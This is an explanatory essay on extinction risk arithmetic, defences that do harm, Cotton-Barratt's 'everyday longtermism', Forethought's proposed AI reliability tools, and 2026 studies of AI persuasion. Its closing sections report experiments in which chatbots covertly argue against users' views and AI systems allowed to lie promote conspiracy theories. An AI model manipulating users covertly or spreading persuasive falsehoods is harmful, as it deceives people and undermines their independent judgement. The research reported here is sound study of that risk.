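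Rodriguez had set out more of the reasoning in an earlier analysis, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, which imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. Her best guess was that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

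That calculation treats the groups as independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger if they are not. If there were a one in ten chance of something killing every group, such as a cold spell much worse than the models predict, the risk would rise from 1 in 3,000 to slightly more than 1 in 10. Her case therefore depends heavily on the claim that no single cause would kill every group, which is plausible for a nuclear winter but much less so for a disaster in which somebody hunts down the survivors.

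As for getting stuck, she thought recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Survivors would have tools to copy, some libraries, and the knowledge that advanced technology was possible. They would also have fuel. She mentioned a mine, in Montana as she recalled, with more coal near the surface than people burned in the first 60 years or so of the Industrial Revolution. Even if 99.999% of people died, growth of 1% a year would restore the population in about 1,200 years.

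Natural causes probably wouldn't wipe out the survivors in that time. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that rate, the risk over 2,000 years is at most about 0.2%. But he also cites a warning that the estimate ignores the fragility of modern civilisation. A few thousand survivors would also be easier to wipe out than the much larger populations of the past.

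Rodriguez had doubts too, and told Wiblin that she leans towards optimism and may expect people to do whatever is technically possible. Small societies sometimes lose skills, as when one group of Tasmanians apparently forgot how to make fire. Some damage might also last for thousands of years, and a recovered civilisation could collapse again. ÓhÉigeartaigh cautions more generally that no comparable species has gone extinct, so experts must rely mostly on their own judgement.

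Suppose Rodriguez is right and *e* is very low for a nuclear war, say 0.001 instead of 0.1. With *c* × *g* at 0.02, the war's contribution to extinction risk falls from 0.002 to 0.00002, and halving *e* reduces that risk by only a hundredth as much as before. This is a reason to move money towards threats that survivors could not escape. Rodriguez concluded roughly the same, saying that relatively fewer resources should go to disasters that would cause collapse but not extinction, and more to dangers such as AI. She still wanted total spending on nuclear war and natural pandemics to rise.

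It is not a reason to prefer prevention over resilience for the war itself, since halving *e* still halves whatever risk remains. The choice there depends on how much each halving costs. Some researchers want to build self-sufficient shelters, while others think shelters would add little because isolated peoples and submarine crews already exist. Rodriguez suggested cheaper measures, such as larger food stocks and stores of useful tools and manuals around the world.

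Uncertainty about *e* also keeps resilience valuable. Someone who is 90% sure that *e* is 0.001, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.1, should use an average of 0.0109. More than nine tenths of that average comes from the more pessimistic value.

### If extinction is not the only thing that matters

The post *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* led to an exchange on an online forum about how to weigh the layers. Its author thought planners should count all the long-term effects of saving lives, including in ordinary times and in small disasters. Small disasters are much more common than enormous ones, so the author expected this to favour prevention over response, and response over resilience.

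Cotton-Barratt replied that he and his co-authors had considered only how to reduce the risk of extinction. He agreed that society as a whole should lean towards response and especially prevention, because they also serve other values. But he found it "weirdly indirect" to estimate effects on extinction from proportional changes in population. The critic answered that the aim had been to value saving lives overall, and that anyone who thought extinction especially bad could adjust the model to give it more weight.

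The numbers from the first example show why both of them could favour prevention:

| Measure | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Halve *c* | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve *g* | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve *e* | 20% | 2% | 0.05% |

All three measures reduce the risk of extinction equally, but only prevention also makes the original catastrophe less likely. If they cost the same, anyone who cares at all about the people a smaller disaster would kill should choose prevention. Resilience is a better choice only if it is cheaper, which it may be, since few governments plan for a world in which most people are dead.

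### Defences that do harm

The formula has no term for damage that a defence might do. Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk". They criticise the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which values a vast, technologically advanced future above almost everything else, but their warning also applies to people who only want to prevent extinction.

Governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and leaders could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act became a basis for mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war had earlier led the country to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons, and to surround them with unprecedented secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died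 where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster.

A technical defence can also create a new danger. Suppose governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war then stopped the spraying. The warming they had held back would arrive very quickly, while people were already struggling to survive the war. In the 2020 paper's terms, a measure against climate change would have become a risk factor.

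These cases count against some defences more than others. Grain stores and asteroid surveys give nobody much power over other people, while worldwide surveillance to catch bioterrorists would give a great deal. Cremer and Kemp want a wider public to deliberate about which risks to accept, and they think researchers dismiss bans on dangerous technologies too quickly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for giving up an accident-prone technology altogether, but they say little about who should decide.

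Adding the side effects of each measure to *c*, *g* and *e* would still miss some of the worst ones. A world government that abolished private laboratories, watched everyone and could never be removed might make extinction by plague much less likely. It would be a success by the formula, although a permanent dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deliberately confined their paper to extinction, so anyone using it to choose policies has to weigh the danger of dictatorship separately.

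## Making better decisions about dangers nobody can foresee, 2020 to 2026

The halving rule helps once somebody has identified a risk and found a way to reduce it. Most people are not in that position, because they don't run laboratories or negotiate treaties, and the danger that matters most in their lifetimes may be one nobody has thought of yet. Part of the 2020 interview is about what most people should do if longtermism is true.

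Cotton-Barratt was working on this question at the time, in a series of forum posts collected as *Everyday Longermism* [sic]. On the strongest version of longtermism, people should judge every decision by its long-term effects, but someone deciding how to vote or whom to hire can rarely predict them. Cotton-Barratt also thought longtermism might gain millions or tens of millions of supporters within one to three decades, and that there might then be too little useful advice to give them.

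### Two everyday longtermists

His provisional answer was that people should try to improve the decisions they see others making, especially the important ones, and otherwise follow ordinary morality. He called this everyday longtermism and illustrated it with invented characters. Bob, a primary school teacher, helps his pupils see themselves as moral actors and rewards clear thinking. Clara, a manager in the technology industry, encourages her team to do things properly and for the right reasons instead of chasing short-term results, and she talks about this at conferences.

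Neither Bob nor Clara is working on a particular danger. One of Bob's pupils may some day have to decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and Clara's team may find a serious fault in a product the week before its launch. Bob and Clara can't know whether either will happen, but good judgement would help in both cases.

The advice about ordinary morality is partly a safety measure. People who learn to think strategically look for positions where their decisions will have large effects, and dishonesty or bad judgement does more harm there. Cotton-Barratt wanted ordinary morality to guard against people who calculate that a harmful act is for the greater good and overlook the indirect harm it does. One example is a leader who uses the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers.

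Cotton-Barratt guessed that everyday longtermism would have very little effect in the following decade or two. He thought it would matter most for decisions more than 50 or 100 years away.

### The web of virtue

Cotton-Barratt set out a more general argument for this kind of advice, which he called the "web of virtue". It has five premises:

1. Most of what matters about people's actions, in expectation, is their effect on the long-term future.
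2. People cannot predict these effects precisely, but they can make reasonable guesses about the broad direction of some of them.
3. Most of the effect passes through critical junctures, which are moments that could turn out in more than one way and whose outcome changes the course of the future.
4. Since people know so little in advance, the best available predictor of whether a critical juncture will turn out well is how far the people and institutions involved have certain virtues, such as wisdom and freedom from corruption.
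5. Anyone who wants others to adopt a virtue should practise it, because people distrust hypocrites.

He concluded that most people should cultivate these virtues in themselves and others, with particular attention to those who may end up near a critical juncture, such as the developers of a powerful technology. Most people will never be near one, but they can influence someone who will. A teacher, for example, can influence a pupil who later influences a colleague on the committee that makes the decision. Each person in the chain has to practise the virtues, or the next is unlikely to take them seriously.

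Cotton-Barratt told sceptics of the third premise to widen the definition of a critical juncture until they could accept the premise. Widening the definition makes the premise easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to argue that most people never encounter a critical juncture.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If the best predictor were instead whether rival groups are racing each other, or how easily a technology can be misused, people should work on those things directly. Cotton-Barratt claimed hardly any evidence for the premise. He said he had given the question some attention for years without thinking of a better predictor, and would probably act on this one until somebody did. He also counted good institutional rules as virtues, which makes the premise more plausible but vaguer, since almost anything that leads to good decisions could then count as a virtue.

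Any one person's effect is also tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 ever takes part in a critical decision, that Bob teaches 1,000 children during his career, and that his teaching improves the decisions of one in 1,000 of the pupils who do take part in one. He then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of improving a critical decision. A longtermist might still think this worthwhile because so much is at stake. 100,000 teachers like Bob could expect to improve one decision between them, though nobody could check afterwards whether they had.

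### How a critical decision goes wrong

To find out which virtues matter, Cotton-Barratt asked what goes wrong without them. Imagine a company that releases a new technology with disastrous results:

| What went wrong | What happened at the company | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | No one had studied the long-term effects | Farsightedness, and earlier research by outsiders |
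| Somebody knew, but not everyone making the decision | An engineer's warning never reached the board | Clear communication, curiosity, humility, protection for whistleblowers, independent review |
| The decision-makers cared too little | The directors thought only about this year | Altruism, longtermism, a sense of how much was at stake |
| They cared more about something else | They were desperate to beat a rival | Integrity, rules on conflicts of interest, cooperation, openness |
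| They knew and cared, but were not competent enough | The safety team could not fix the fault | More competent people in charge, technical solutions from elsewhere |

Cotton-Barratt worried about power struggles more than any other competing motive, and he thought even the fear of a power struggle could distort a decision. Improving how people decide would also reduce poor decision-making, one of the risk factors in the 2020 paper.

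The first two rows are failures of an epistemic system. Researchers far from the decision can help with the first failure by working out in advance what kinds of action could end badly, which Cotton-Barratt compares to building lighthouses. They know fewer details than the people who will face the decision, but they have more time to think. Their work is useful only if the decision-makers can find it and have reason to trust it.

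### Would giving money do more good?

One forum reader, a former teacher, doubted that Bob was spending his effort well. The reader thought that even in a world with five million longtermists, a typical teacher would do more good by giving more money and choosing charities better than by trying to change how pupils think, because large and lasting effects on pupils are hard to achieve. The reader also feared that people who had done something easy and virtuous would feel they had done their share.

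Another reader doubted that longtermists would run out of specific problems to fund. If 300 million people earning $30,000 a year each gave away 10% of their income, they would give about $1 trillion a year. Climate change alone could absorb that much, depending on how much warming people were willing to accept.

Cotton-Barratt answered that longtermists would still face everyday decisions, whatever they gave, and that making those decisions well was good practice for more important ones. He also estimated how much longtermists would have to spend in total each year before everyday efforts did as much good as donations. As total spending rises, each extra dollar does less good, so other uses of people's time compare better with donating. His figures were $1 billion to $10 billion for Clara and $100 billion to $1 trillion for Bob. He called them "super crude", said he might well disagree with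 them later, and left out the value of the practice.

By these estimates, the former teacher was right about Bob. Five million people giving $3,000 each would supply $15 billion a year, enough for Clara's efforts to compete with donating but far too little for Bob's. The argument from climate change is less convincing, because a problem can absorb $1 trillion without the last dollar achieving much. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's rule for research problems, an extra dollar does only a hundredth as much good at $1 trillion a year as at $10 billion.

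A third reader complained that Cotton-Barratt was working out from scratch, and often less well, what people who work on policy already know. The reader recommended COM-B, a model of behaviour change that the reader believed was fairly standard in governance reform in developing countries. In COM-B, behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. An honest, able official with no safe way to report a danger has the capability and motivation but lacks the opportunity. Cotton-Barratt's protection for whistleblowers would help that official, but someone who starts from a list of virtues could easily overlook opportunity in other cases. Cotton-Barratt had himself suggested that research on how groups come to make good or bad decisions might be very useful.

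### Tracking who is reliable

Cotton-Barratt is now a research consultant, and since March 2025 he has co-written a series of articles published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is still trying to improve decisions, but now through software, which could spread much faster than good character. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which he wrote with Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut, describes five AI tools that could help people work out what to trust.

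One of them would rate public figures on their past statements. The software would compile a database of a person's public statements, pick out specific claims, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the factual claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and check whether the person had kept the promises on time. The software would use the results to rate the person separately on each type of claim. Readers could inspect the method and see, for example, that a minister is reliable about taxes but always promises too much on health.

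Vague claims are harder to score. The proposal is to average the score over the plausible interpretations, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose an official says a vaccine will be ready "soon", and it arrives after eight months. If there is a 70% chance that listeners took "soon" to mean within a year and a 30% chance that they took it to mean within a month, the prediction scores 0.7. People might also try to protect their ratings by saying only boring things or deleting old mistakes, so the software would track both habits.

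The authors think this is more or less feasible already, at a cost of a few cents to a few hundred dollars per person rated. Persuading people to use and trust the ratings would be harder, especially since unreliable people would have strong reasons to attack them or set up rival ratings. The operators might also have to defend themselves in court.

### Tracing where a claim came from

A second tool, which the authors call provenance tracing, would work roughly as follows:

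1. Break a document into separate claims, and mark whether each is new or borrowed, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
2. Follow the citations for each claim back to the original data, and estimate the likely source where the writer gives none.
3. Calculate how reliable the claim is from the quality of the sources at every stage, allowing for conflicts of interest and for authors who cite each other in a circle.
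4. Store the assessments in a public database, where others can reuse or dispute them.
5. Let readers open a short summary beside the claim, with the full chain of sources behind it.

A reader who saw five insurers give similar figures could then discover that all five figures came from one model. The main technical problem is that mistakes accumulate. If the software identified the source correctly 95% of the time at each stage, it would trace a ten-stage chain without error only about 60% of the time.

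Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors expect most of the benefit to come from a change in incentives. People are less likely to lie if they know it will make them look bad. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a successful lie and loses 40 if someone exposes it. On average, lying gains support only while the chance of exposure is below 20%, so software that raised the chance from 10% to 30% would make honesty the better choice. But in a country where voters expect politicians to lie, an exposed liar might lose only 2 points, and lying would gain support on average until the chance of exposure passed 83%. Better detection may therefore do little to reduce lying unless people also start to mind being lied to.

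Both tools would also be more useful for spreading knowledge than for discovering dangers. Nobody can score a prediction about human extinction in time to learn from it, and a danger no one has thought of has no sources to trace. The authors have separately proposed AI tools for forecasting and planning, which are more relevant to unknown dangers. However, the accuracy of those tools on unprecedented events would be just as hard to test.

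### How AI could make reasoning worse

In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, published by Forethought in April 2026, Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt discuss the dangers. They think AI could make collective reasoning much better or much worse, and they don't claim to know which is more likely.

Some of the damage could be unintentional. AI may speed up technological change until people can't keep track of events. It can also produce realistic fake evidence and large amounts of plausible but false material in subjects where checking is difficult. People may trust an early AI adviser so much that they never switch to a better one, or lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Some could get nearly all their information through AI systems that shield them from outside views.

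Governments, companies and other powerful groups could also do harm deliberately. They could use AI to write propaganda tailored to each reader, cast doubt on trustworthy institutions, or monitor people and punish unwelcome opinions. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt point out that this doesn't require a grand plan. A company might train a system to increase its profits without asking how that affects what users believe.

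They expect early successes and failures to compound. People who reason well are better at choosing tools that help them reason, while developers who train new systems on false material produce systems that repeat it. Propaganda has historically needed many willing helpers, and people gradually learned to distrust it. AI could replace the helpers and change the methods faster than people adapt. Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden write in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* that, as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. Propagandists would presumably benefit from the same automation.

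### How persuasive is AI?

Propaganda is the easiest of these dangers to study, because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

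The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, trailed the AI even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After eight hours of coaching based on the same AI, they were still about four points behind. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for canvassers.

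Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage mainly to the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This supports Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt's fear of plausible falsehoods and suggests that readers would benefit from independent checks.

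However, the effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

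These participants had also agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a biased personal assistant. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

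The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world.

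This is good evidence against the idea that a slightly biased chatbot will soon change everyone's politics. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case that Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt describe, in which people depend on AI for most of what they know and rarely hear another view. The study tested only occasional arguments about one policy over eight weeks, and people still had newspapers and friends. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election if the owner of a popular chatbot achieved it across the whole electorate.

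Developers can make some kinds of manipulation harder. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Systems allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory. But simply instructing the systems to provide only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time. A later correction also reversed the damage. Much therefore depends on whether the people who build and deploy these systems include such safeguards, and on whether a manager like Clara insists on them when they are bad for business.
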